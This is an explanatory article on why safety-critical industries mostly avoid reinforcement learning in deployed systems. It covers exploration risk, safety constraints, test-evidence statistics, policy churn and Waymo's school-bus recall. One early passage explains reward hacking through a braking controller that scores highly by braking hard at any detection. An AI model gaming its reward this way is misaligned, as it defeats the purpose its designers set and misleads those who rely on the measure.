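# Why safety-critical industries avoid online reinforcement learning in deployed systems

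## What it means for a deployed system to keep learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The method helped produce AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as well as controllers for high-altitude balloons and for tokamaks, the ring-shaped machines that confine fusion plasma. It is also a common stage in training large language models. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the techniques that turn a broadly trained text predictor into a usable product.

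Very few cars, medical treatments or aircraft learn this way while in use. In industries where a malfunction can kill people or ruin a firm, engineers mostly finish training a system before they release it. The practice extends well beyond those industries. Reinforcement learning is built on learning from interaction, but agents trained with it "typically stop learning" once they enter real use, as Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi observe in *Position* (2026), a paper that argues against the practice. Their examples include AlphaGo, the balloons and the tokamak.

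### The learning loop

Suppose a car has a controller that can brake gently or hard. When an obstacle appears, the controller measures the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle, then picks a braking strength. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. After the stop, it receives a reward, a number the designers use to stand in for what they want. The reward might start at 10 points, with deductions for stopping too close to the obstacle and for throwing the passengers forward.

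The controller keeps an estimate of the reward each action will bring. At 50 km/h on a dry road, it might estimate 6 for gentle braking and 4 for hard braking. It brakes gently, the stop goes well, and the reward is 8. The controller then moves its estimate for gentle braking towards 8 by a fraction called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 6 + 0.1 × (8 − 6) = 6.2. The controller learns by repeating this calculation over many stops.

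A controller that always picks the higher-rated action will never brake hard at that speed, so its rating of hard braking stays at 4 even if new brake pads have made hard stops worth 7. The remedy is exploration, which means taking actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. One simple scheme picks the best-rated action most of the time and a random one otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with two actions and a random choice one time in ten. Half of the random choices land on the better-rated action, so the controller takes the worse-rated one 5% of the time, or in one stop out of twenty.

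The worse action gets the same 5% share whether the two actions are rated 1 and 9 or 4.9 and 5.1. In Boltzmann exploration, another scheme in the same overview, the share depends on the gap between the ratings. At a typical setting, the worse action gets a 12% share when the ratings are 4 and 6, and almost none when they are 1 and 9. Under either scheme, the car will sometimes brake in the way it estimates to be worse, because the controller gathers evidence by trying such actions.

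The reward can also be poorly designed. If the designers score only the distance left to the obstacle, the controller can earn a high reward by braking hard as soon as it detects anything. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its measured reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

Unlike in this toy example, rewards in real systems often arrive many actions later, so the estimates have to include later rewards as well as immediate ones. Real systems also usually use a neural network instead of a short table of ratings, and the network can have billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters.

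### Three meanings of "online"

A designer who does not want a car to experiment on public roads can train it on recorded driving instead. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded behaviour, usually that of human experts. Given ten thousand logged stops, the controller learns to predict how hard the driver braked in each. This method needs no reward, provided the recorded drivers are good. Offline reinforcement learning also learns from a fixed set of records without taking new actions, but it uses the rewards that followed each recorded action, so it can in principle pick out the better habits from mediocre driving.

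Offline reinforcement learning is weakest on actions that are missing from its training data. If no driver in the log ever braked hard at 50 km/h in the rain, the data contain no direct evidence of what would have happened, and the controller cannot try it to find out. Designers accept this limit where experiments would be dangerous, costly, slow or unethical, which are the settings the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a natural fit for the method.

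Online reinforcement learning, by contrast, keeps acting and learns from the new results. It can do this in a simulator, on a test track or on a street with customers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared offline, "semi-online" and online methods for language models. The online and semi-online methods performed about equally well, and both clearly beat the offline one. All three methods trained a model on mathematics problems and written instructions, so "online" did not mean that the model was learning while in service.

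The term "on-policy" adds to the confusion. On-policy learning uses data that the current policy produced, while off-policy learning uses data from elsewhere, such as a human driver or an earlier version of the system. Zhao and colleagues point out that this distinction concerns whose behaviour the data record, whereas online and offline concern whether fresh interaction continues. A braking controller that practises in a simulator and learns from its own stops is both online and on-policy, and puts nobody at risk. A controller in a customer's car that learns from the owner's braking is learning in service, but off-policy.

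Some commercial products do combine the two ideas. Many algorithms adjust a policy directly towards the actions that earned high reward, and in their basic form they need data from the version they are adjusting. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how this requirement affected a feature of the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit. Each update made the existing user data stale, and the company could get fresh data only by releasing the new version to users. A firm that wants to learn from its customers this way therefore has a technical reason to release new versions quickly.

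The disputed practice, called live learning here, is one kind of online learning, in which a deployed system changes its policy using rewards from its own actions in real service.

### Learned and learning systems

The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2024, divides AI into "learned" systems, which are static in the operating environment, and "learning" systems, which continue to change there. The FAA avoided the terms "off-line" and "on-line" learning, which some experts use, because readers might think "on-line" meant that a system learns while connected to the Internet.

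The distinction between learned and learning systems matters to the FAA because it affects what engineers can check. They can test and analyse a learned system as part of the aircraft's design, and the aircraft then flies with the version that passed. A learning system keeps changing in use, so it is "not possible to qualify each version", and any assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats assurance of that process as a research topic.

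The designer of a learned system may record data in flight, train the system further and deploy an update, so long as each new version goes through safety assurance. Even a policy trained by reinforcement learning on a million simulated landings is a learned system if its parameters don't change in flight.

### A scale with four steps

Two categories are enough for an aircraft regulator, but they are so coarse that a controller nobody has touched in ten years would be grouped with one its maker replaces every afternoon. Four levels, ordered by how quickly a system's experience in service can change its behaviour there, separate such cases better.

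At one end is the frozen policy, whose parameters do not change while it is in service. The tokamak controller belongs here: its developers trained it extensively beforehand and then held it fixed. The cost of freezing appears when conditions move. Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021), in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot arm that has learned to pick up one type of object at one place on a factory line. If the factory changes the object or moves it along the line, the frozen arm will probably fail. The general name for such a gap between training conditions and the conditions a system meets is distribution shift. (Fixed parameters do not quite guarantee fixed behaviour, since a software agent may carry notes from one task to the next, a complication that returns with AI agents.)

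The next approach is gated updates, in which the operator releases a new version every few weeks or months, after it has passed tests. The new version may be trained on data from service. Ride-hailing companies once updated their systems for matching drivers to riders on a similar schedule. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) reports that the companies trained a system on historical trips, then ran it without updates for an extended time, such as a week, while new data accumulated for the next round. The protection gated updates provide depends on the tests. In aviation, the tests are demanding enough that the FAA expects them to limit how often a designer can update.

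Rapid retraining shortens the cycle to hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor releases a new version of its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. Each version is trained on users' responses and goes through automated tests before release. Although each version is fixed once released, this is still live learning because the reward comes from what the model did for real users. Tests that fit within a five-hour cycle are too short to observe a harm that takes a week to appear.

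With continuous change, the system learns while it is working. Lyft, the American ride-hailing company, began matching drivers with riders this way in 2021. Its algorithm estimates how much a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the following hours, and uses these estimates to choose matches every few seconds. After each match, it updates the estimates with the same arithmetic as in the braking example, plus a term for future earnings. Suppose the estimate for Oakland at 7 am is $225, and a driver there takes a $45 trip to a part of San Francisco where the estimate is $200. Together, the trip and its destination are worth $245, which is $20 more than expected (leaving aside a small discount for time). With a learning rate of 0.1, the Oakland estimate rises to $227. The algorithm treats a driver who gets no match as having made a four-second trip for no fare, which slightly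 lowers the estimate.

Azagirre and colleagues concede that people find it hard to trust an algorithm that changes itself while it runs, and say that few critical operations use one. Two of their choices show what it took to trust one at Lyft. They ruled out deep neural networks as too opaque for real-time use in such a central component, and used a simpler sum of weighted factors. Because there was no separate version to test, they tested the learning process itself, switching it on and off across Lyft's markets for a month and comparing the hours when it was on with those when it was off. This is close to what the FAA says a learning system would need, although a poor match between driver and rider does far less harm than a bad landing.

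Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate form of continual learning. They instead distinguish systems by who decides when and how to update, people outside the system or the system itself. That division is reasonable if the goal is the best average performance. For safety, it seems more important whether a person or a test checks a changed policy before it acts on the public. By that criterion, Composer is closer to an updated aircraft system than to Lyft, despite its speed.

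### Two awkward cases

A self-tuning thermostat measures how long a house takes to warm up and starts the boiler earlier on cold mornings. It changes continuously while running, as Lyft's algorithm does, and nobody tests the new setting. But it adjusts only one or two numbers in a formula that an engineer wrote, and its maker can cap them. It estimates those numbers from measurements, so it doesn't need to try odd heating schedules to see what reward they bring. Control engineers call this approach adaptive control, and for many such controllers they can prove in advance the conditions under which the adjustment settles down. The aerospace industry has used self-tuning systems for decades; an aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel, and its controls may have to allow for that. The thermostat therefore changes continuously without using live reinforcement learning, and its place on the scale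 is a poor guide to its danger, which depends on how much can change as well as how fast.

In a car fleet retrained on its own logs, each car runs a frozen policy, even though the fleet may seem to learn continuously. The company collects the logs, trains a new policy, tests it and sends it out to the cars. This is a gated update and, in the FAA's terms, a learned system. The robotaxi company Waymo uses training loops broadly of this kind. If a company only uses the logs to imitate good driving, the training may not involve reinforcement learning.

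The fleet would come closer to live learning if the company shipped a new version every night after a quick automated check. It would also come closer if the company gave different cars different policies to see which scored better, because the fleet as a whole would then be exploring, even though no single car would be learning.

### What the caution is about

Safety-critical industries mostly avoid live learning, especially the continuous kind. A frozen policy or a gated update can still come from any amount of trial and error in a simulator, so it is increasingly false that these industries avoid reinforcement learning altogether. In 2021 Whittlestone and colleagues expected that most high-impact uses of deep reinforcement learning would need some form of continual learning, because a policy that cannot adapt suits only tightly controlled, unchanging settings. Five years later, Behdin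 and colleagues were still trying to persuade practitioners to stop freezing their policies. Reinforcement learning had spread a good deal in the meantime, mostly without continual learning.

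## The cost of trying unknown actions on real people and roads

The most direct argument against live learning is that it requires exploration. A system that learns from reward improves by taking actions it has not tried. Some of those actions do serious harm, and the system cannot tell which ones before it tries them. Once it is in service, the harm falls on passengers, patients and bystanders. If these premises hold, a live-learning system will sooner or later hurt someone while working as designed.

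Low rates of exploration are little protection at scale. Suppose a fleet of cars makes one million decisions a day and 0.1% of them are exploratory. If one in a thousand of those exploratory actions is dangerous, the fleet takes one dangerous action a day:

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1

If one decision in ten were exploratory, the figure would be 100 a day. If one dangerous action in fifty injures someone, even one dangerous action a day would cause about seven injuries a year. If the cars explored a tenth as often, they would gather evidence a tenth as fast and still take as many dangerous actions for each lesson learned. That number falls only if the system gets better at choosing what to try.

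### How well the premises hold

A system can often improve without trying anything new in service, through imitation, simulated practice or self-tuning like the thermostat's. But it must explore to find the best possible behaviour in surroundings that nobody has fully described. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, in a sufficiently difficult environment, an agent that explores enough to be sure of becoming optimal is eventually destroyed or incapacitated by its own exploration.

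How much harm an untried action can do depends on the job. Even in dangerous jobs, a wrong decision is not always unsafe, as Bragg and Habli (2018) point out in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* But theories of learning by trial and error typically assume either that no action has irreversible effects or that the agent starts afresh with each episode (a complete attempt at a task), as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. That suits a video game, where a wrecked car is restored in the next round.

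The third premise, that the learner cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones in advance, is true of a learner that starts with no knowledge. For such a learner, Plaut and colleagues write, "any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster". But engineers never start from nothing, and they can design a braking controller to avoid walls without letting it hit one first. Plaut and colleagues therefore give their learner two kinds of help. It can ask a mentor what to do, and it can assume that an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Even with this help, they prove, in some cases any learner must either keep asking constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough for a standard algorithm to learn, both the rate of asking and the extra risk fall towards zero over time.

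Learning about rare harms from experience is also slow. Suppose one way of merging onto a motorway causes a crash once in 10,000 attempts and another once in 20,000. After 100,000 merges of each kind, the worse method would have caused about ten crashes on average and the better one about five, and a gap of that size could still be chance. A system that learned only from its own outcomes would therefore need more than fifteen crashes to tell the two methods apart. A runtime monitor, a separate component that overrides dangerous actions, might prevent some of those crashes.

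Deployment differs from development in who bears the harm. On a test track, the developer chooses the risks, and mostly its own staff are exposed to them. On public roads, the risks also fall on passengers, who may have agreed to ride with a system that is still learning, and on pedestrians, who have not.

### Nine obstacles outside the laboratory

Many machines have no separate place to train, so their exploratory actions "do not come for free", as Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) put it in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*. The three Google researchers listed nine obstacles to using the method on real systems:

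- learning from fixed logs
- learning on the real system from few samples
- large numbers of sensors and controls
- safety constraints
- hidden or changing conditions
- poorly specified rewards
- operators who want explanations
- decisions in real time
- delays

Exploration is harder in deployed systems than in games, partly because samples are scarce. A researcher can run thousands of copies of a game, but each cooling plant or vehicle exists only once. In a slow process, a single step can take from an hour to several months. The system must also behave acceptably while it learns, which limits what it tries, so its records cover few of the situations it might meet.

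When rewards are delayed, a system can repeat a mistake many times before anyone can see it. Suppose a clinic gives a new dose to 20 new patients a day and the effect shows after 90 days. By the time the first result arrives, 1,800 patients have had the dose.

Partial observation means that the sensors miss something important, such as wear in a motor or build-up in a pipe. Two stops that look identical to a braking controller may end differently because the pads were more worn in one of them, and the controller's learning algorithm can treat the difference as random noise or as an effect of the controller's action. Conditions also change while the system learns, as when a pump loses efficiency. Earlier data is then no longer valid, so the system has to keep exploring for as long as it is in service.

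System owners often lack a clear picture of what they want, so they specify rewards poorly. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that when an agent improves one measure, the owners discover others it should have maintained. They can correct the reward and start again in a simulator, but in a deployed system people have already experienced the behaviour that exposed the omission. The researchers also warn against judging a policy by its average performance, since a factory needs a controller that works on every robot.

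There has since been progress on some of these obstacles. Paduraru, Mankowitz and colleagues (2021), in a longer paper of the same name, formally defined the obstacles and analysed their effects. The 2019 paper had proposed a simulated humanoid, with limits on its joints and posture, as a test bed. By November 2026, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology had trained control policies in simulation and run them on a physical humanoid, a Unitree G1, without further training (*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The policies set the robot's joint positions 50 times a second. During training, the researchers randomly varied friction, disturbances and sensor errors so that the real robot would resemble conditions covered in training. They did the same for a small drone, where they also varied the delay between command and movement.

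Large numbers of controls, real-time decisions and short delays are no longer obstacles for robots like these. Rewards that take months to arrive, hidden causes and unclear goals remain obstacles, especially where nobody has a faithful simulator. The humanoid explored in simulation, so its success makes live learning less necessary for such machines but provides little evidence about whether live learning would be safe.

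### Limits on average cost

The standard way to put safety into the mathematics is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the usual model of a task in reinforcement learning: a set of situations, the actions available in each, the chances of what follows, and the rewards. The constrained version adds a cost for undesirable events and a limit on it:

maximise E[R(π)] subject to E[C(π)] ≤ d

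Here π is the policy, R the total reward in an episode, C the total cost, d the limit, and E the average over many episodes. A task with several kinds of cost has a limit for each.

When safety is measured separately from reward, designers don't have to decide how many minutes saved would justify a near miss. On a squatting task, Mestres and colleagues found that an ordinary algorithm with a penalty for unsafe postures did about as well as their constrained method, but only with the right penalty, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

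The weakness is that the expectation, E, makes the limit apply only to the average cost. Suppose the cost is the number of hours a patient spends with dangerously low blood pressure, and the limit is one hour on average. A policy that gives every patient one such hour meets the limit, but so does a policy that spares 23 patients entirely and leaves the twenty-fourth in danger for a whole day. On the road, a policy can likewise meet an average limit despite a terrible trip if thousands of other trips go smoothly.

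One stricter version of the constraint, in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026), applies a limit at every decision and adds up only the excesses, so a very safe moment cannot offset a dangerous one. The algorithm can still break the limit while it learns. In general, the guaranteed ceiling on the total excess grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes roughly double it. The ceiling rises much more slowly if unsafe actions exceed the limit by a clear margin.

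Another option is to limit the probability that anything unsafe happens during a trip. Mestres and colleagues show that a strict enough limit on an average can do this. If the cost counts unsafe moments and must average fewer than 0.001 per trip, then fewer than one trip in a thousand can be unsafe, because every unsafe trip contains at least one such moment. A fleet making 100,000 trips a day could still have nearly 100 unsafe ones. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments did not meet some conditions of their proofs, including the required number of practice runs per update. The strictest constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires every run to stay within its cost limit with probability 1.

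Averages also hide how risk accumulates over time. Suppose a learner's chance of causing a catastrophe is 1/2 on its first decision, 1/3 on its second, and so on down to 1/100 on its ninety-ninth. The average risk per decision is about 4% and falling towards zero, but the chance of getting through all 99 decisions is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 99/100, or 1/100. Many guarantees in learning theory ensure only that the average loss per decision will vanish. Plaut and colleagues require the total extra risk to vanish too, as does *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), in which the learner acts alone in familiar situations and asks for help in the rest.

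### Exploring outwards from a safe start

Some methods aim to prevent harm during learning by starting from behaviour known to be safe and extending it a little at a time. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use the example of a rover on Mars that must avoid steep ground. It starts on a few map cells that its operators know to be safe. If a cell measures at least 10 points above the safety threshold, and safety cannot fall by more than 2 points per metre, then every cell within five metres must also be safe. The rover adds those cells to its safe area if it can reach them and return, then heads for the most uncertain part of that area's edge. In simulations on real Martian terrain data, the method made no unsafe moves, while an older method made one.

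The guarantee holds only if someone supplies the safe starting area and the figure of 2 points per metre, and knows where each movement will take the rover. The ground must also stay the same. A road fits these conditions poorly because whether a position is safe depends on what other people do, and a gap in traffic can close in a second.

The figure for how fast safety can change is hard to set even in simpler problems. SafeOpt, a family of methods for tuning machines safely, relies on a bound on the overall roughness of the unknown safety function. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue that engineers currently cannot derive that bound from what they know about a machine. To their knowledge, all earlier implementations had also replaced the proven safety margins with a rule of thumb, which voids the guarantee. In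 their numerical experiments, guessing the bound and using the rule of thumb both led to safety violations. A bound that is too conservative can instead leave the algorithm with nothing it is allowed to try, according to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the longer study behind that paper.

Fiedler and colleagues prefer a limit on steepness, like the rover's, because engineers can sometimes work it out from physics. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) replies that such a limit is about as hard to estimate as the roughness bound, and offers a way to estimate the roughness bound from data. Both sides accept that the method needs an assumption, but they disagree about which one engineers can best justify.

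Scale is a separate difficulty. The rover's map had only 1,600 cells, but a car's camera might record more situations than anyone could list. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, handle larger problems by starting from a cautious policy instead of a safe area. Their algorithm, SOOPER, keeps a running total of the cost so far in an episode. Before each action, it adds a pessimistic estimate of the further cost of taking that action and then handing over to the cautious policy. If the limit is 10 and the total so far is 6, the new action goes ahead when the estimate is 3, but the cautious policy takes over at once when it is 5.

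The team tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, making 60 control decisions a second. Across five repetitions, the car ended up with roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within its cost limit throughout. This is evidence that a physical machine can explore within limits. However, the limit was on average cost, and the car returned to a starting position after each attempt. Wendl and colleagues leave open how to protect particular states with high probability and how to learn in one continuous run without resets, both of which ordinary traffic would require.

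### Wayve's car on a private road

In 2018, a full-sized car learned by trial and error to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment, which the British company Wayve ran with a two-seat Renault Twizy. A neural network received images from one camera, along with the car's speed and steering angle, and chose the steering and a target speed. The reward amounted to the distance the car covered before the safety driver took over. To explore, the software added random variation to the network's commands. The team had to tune this variation carefully, because more of it improved exploration but made the safety driver less comfortable.

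Each episode ended when the driver intervened or the speed passed 10 km/h. The driver then put the car back in the middle of the lane while the onboard computer spent about 25 seconds updating the policy. The best version, which first compressed each image into a short summary, needed 11 episodes, 15 minutes and 195.5 metres of training, after which it drove the whole route without an intervention. A version that used the raw images took 35 episodes to train and needed one intervention in the test. Driving straight ahead at a constant speed led to 11 interventions.

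Training episodes in the best run averaged about 18 metres. That was tolerable at walking or cycling pace on an empty road, with a person ready to brake. When other drivers wanted to use the road, the team stopped and deleted the episode from training. The team had already found the learning settings in a simulator, so the count of 11 episodes excludes much of the trial and error.

The experiment showed that a real car can learn a simple skill from very little driving. The car was tested on the same route it trained on, with a safety driver, and did not face junctions, pedestrians, traffic or higher speeds. Kendall and colleagues also noted that the reward provides a weaker training signal as the car improves, because interventions become rarer. Progress would therefore slow once mostly rare errors remained.

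At the time, Wayve imagined a fleet that would start at 95% of the quality of a human driver and learn from there, according to a passage quoted in Osborne Clarke's *Is there a better way for autonomous cars to learn to drive?*. The company said the system might be "super-human" after a few months of feedback from safety drivers (Smart Cities Dive). In a later demonstration, it focused on copying human driving instead (Wayve, 2019).

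### People learn on the job too

New drivers practise on public roads and junior doctors on real patients. Companies release products and correct them after complaints. If society accepts this, it may seem inconsistent to forbid machines to do the same. The arithmetic at the start of this section also leaves out the benefits of exploration. If a fleet already takes 50 dangerous actions a day, and adding one exploratory dangerous action a day would soon halve that number, then refusing to explore leads to more dangerous actions than exploring. Bragg and Habli similarly warn that excessive safety constraints might reduce overall safety.

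The objection is a good argument against banning all learning from service, but human training is a poor model for unsupervised exploration. A driving instructor has a brake pedal, and a senior surgeon can take over from a trainee. Trainees also take on responsibility in stages, such as driving on quiet streets before motorways. The paper on curiosity compares this to the way parents arrange a child's surroundings: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." Medicine does experiment on patients, but through regulated clinical trials. Wayve's experiment resembles these practices because its car had a supervisor and an easy road. To justify 50 dangerous actions a day, the fleet's owners would have to know that exploration would bring the improvement and that a simulator or a test track could not. Bragg and Habli doubt that anyone can establish before deployment that a reinforcement learning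 algorithm will decide safely, and they expect wrong decisions to be most likely early in operation.

Mistakes also spread differently in fleets than among people. New drivers make different errors on different days, and one driver's bad habit stays with that driver, but one update can change 10,000 cars overnight. If the new policy mishandles a situation that each car meets once a month, the fleet will mishandle it more than 300 times on the first day. A correction can reach every car just as quickly, but only after someone notices the problem. Letting each car learn separately would keep mistakes local, but the fleet would then contain 10,000 different policies, each needing its own evidence of safety.

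## Why test evidence belongs to one fixed version

A test shows how one policy behaved, so nobody can qualify every version of a system that keeps changing, as the FAA pointed out. A carmaker can argue that a new policy is similar enough to the old one for the old results to count, but that argument needs its own evidence. This problem would remain even if exploration were harmless.

The more testing a policy needs, the more it matters that the evidence applies to only one version. A few days of driving may be enough to estimate how often a policy makes minor faults, but estimating how often it causes deaths takes far more.

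### A bound from failure-free driving

Suppose a car has the same small chance, p, of causing a death on every mile, whatever happened on the miles before. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The higher p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. Engineers commonly reject any value of p that would give such a record less than a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore

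p ≈ 3/n

After 300 miles without a failure, the 95% upper limit on a car's failure rate is one failure in 100 miles. After 3 million, it is one in a million miles. The 95% means that a car with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a failure. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below the limit.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its developer needs

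n = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To measure a death rate near the human one to within 20%, Kalra and Paddock calculated, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles.

Larger fleets shorten the wait, provided the policy stays the same. Assume a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. With one version throughout, it would reach 275 million miles in about 16 months. Now assume that the owner installs a new policy every five hours, the fastest pace at which Cursor releases its coding model. Each version would then drive

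4,000,000 × 5/168 ≈ 119,000 miles

Driving that distance without a death shows only that the death rate is below about 2.5 per 100,000 miles, which is some 2,300 times the human rate. The table gives this upper limit for longer intervals, again assuming no deaths.

| Time each version stays in service | Miles per version | Upper limit, as a multiple of the human death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 119,000 | 2,300 |
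| 1 week | 4 million | 69 |
| 13 weeks | 52 million | 5 |
| 69 weeks | 275 million | 1 |

The cars on the five-hour schedule might be excellent, but the miles driven on any one version could not rule out that the version was terrible. If a policy changed after every decision, each version would have almost no record of its own.

The rates of more common events are easier to bound. American drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without a crash would show that a version crashes no more often than they do. The assumed fleet drives that far in under three days. But if a version runs for only five hours, even a crash-free record could show only that its crash rate is less than about 13 times the human rate.

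The formula also assumes that roads, weather and traffic stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list argues that such best-case calculations are useful for exposing overoptimistic claims. If a developer's mileage is too small under constant conditions, it is certainly too small when conditions change.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

In the table, each new version starts with no evidence, which is too pessimistic. Engineers usually rerun a stored set of tests on every new version, which is called regression testing. If a new policy handles 30,000 recorded scenes without a failure, the same formula gives an upper bound of one in 10,000 on its failure rate for scenes of that kind. But the stored set contains only the scenes that somebody thought to keep. And if engineers keep adjusting a policy until it passes, the pass is weaker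 evidence about how it will handle scenes outside the set.

Simulation removes the limit on mileage. By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). A company with that capacity could test every version over 275 million simulated miles. That would bound how often the policy fails in the simulator, but the company would still have to show that simulated pedestrians and wet roads are close enough to real ones.

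Zhao and colleagues offer a Bayesian method for combining such evidence with road miles. An assessor starts with a degree of belief and revises it as results arrive. The method is conservative because it makes the least favourable assumptions that fit what the assessor is prepared to state. Before road testing, the assessor in their main example is 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because a simple and thoroughly checked safety system backs up the learned parts.

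If 90 of 100 car designs were that safe and the other ten were no safer than human drivers, about 89 of the 90 would drive 69 million miles without a death. So would about five of the ten, since a car with the human death rate has a 47% chance of doing so. About 95% of the designs with clean records would then be the safe kind. The assessor, who started with 90% confidence, therefore reaches 95% after 69 million miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who started with only 10% confidence would need 476 million.

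Then the company replaces Version A with Version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse, A's 69 million miles count in full and B needs no road testing. At 99% confidence, B needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, far more than A did. Zhao and colleagues call this an apparent paradox. It arises because the assessor had a strong direct reason to expect A to be safe, but expects B to be safe only because it probably matches A. In the least favourable case, A is nearly perfect and B is barely as good as a human driver, and no amount of driving in A is evidence against that.

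So even a 1% doubt about whether an update was harmless can greatly reduce the value of old evidence. The assumed fleet takes almost five weeks to drive 19 million miles, and updating every five hours would produce about 160 versions in that time. The doubt also grows with each update. If each update independently has a 99% chance of being harmless, the chance that all 34 in a week are harmless is 0.99³⁴, or about 71%.

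Evidence loses value even when only the surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor in this example is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, because difficult scenes make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. Even so, 1,000 winter scenes without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

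A developer can also release a version in stages, using its record so far to justify each expansion. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes one such scheme, confidence bootstrapping, by Bishop and colleagues. A few cars drive first, which limits the harm if the version is bad, and their failure-free miles support a cautious prediction about the next period. The scheme requires a version that stays unchanged long enough to build up a record.

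### Small updates, large changes

A small change to a neural network policy's parameters may cause a large change in its behaviour. A developer therefore cannot assume that most of the old test evidence still applies just because each update is small.

If the braking controller rates gentle braking at 5.1 and hard braking at 4.9, a small update that lowers the first rating by 0.15 and raises the second by 0.15 will make the car brake hard instead of gently. This can happen even if the update didn't involve that situation, because a network uses the same parameters to rate every situation. Training on a few stops on wet roads can therefore change the ratings for dry ones. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines "churn" as this kind of unexpected change in situations outside the training batch.

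*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a single update changes the preferred action of programs that learn to play Atari video games. The preferred action changed in about 9% of situations in one set-up, where each update used only 32 recorded moves, and in about 6% in a second set-up. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of situations. Their median guess was 1,000, but the measured answer was about one.

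Churn continued at roughly 5% per update late in training, when the programs' scores had stopped improving. This may be the most awkward finding for a safety engineer, because a steady average score can hide a changing set of mistakes. If a car stops handling one junction well and starts handling another well, its average can stay the same, but last month's tests of the first junction no longer show how the car behaves there.

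These programs played games and chose from a short list of actions by comparing ratings. A driving policy trained by another method may change less. Schaul and colleagues also found that churn fell when the training method widened the gaps between ratings, and fell dramatically when the programs learned by adjusting a simple weighted sum instead of a deep network. Lyft's live-learning algorithm uses a similar weighted sum, so its updates are probably easier to predict than a deep network's.

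### The school-bus recall

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis began to drive past stopped school buses. Waymo described the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in a filing the agency published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). This was a recall only in the legal sense, because Waymo owned all the cars and fixed them with a software update.

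Waymo had long designed its cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles" such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

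According to Waymo, the rule about priority vehicles already existed and had not caused this behaviour before. The company changed one component and a different one produced a new fault, so earlier evidence about the unchanged component had also lost some of its value. Waymo did not explain in the filing why its pre-release tests missed the problem.

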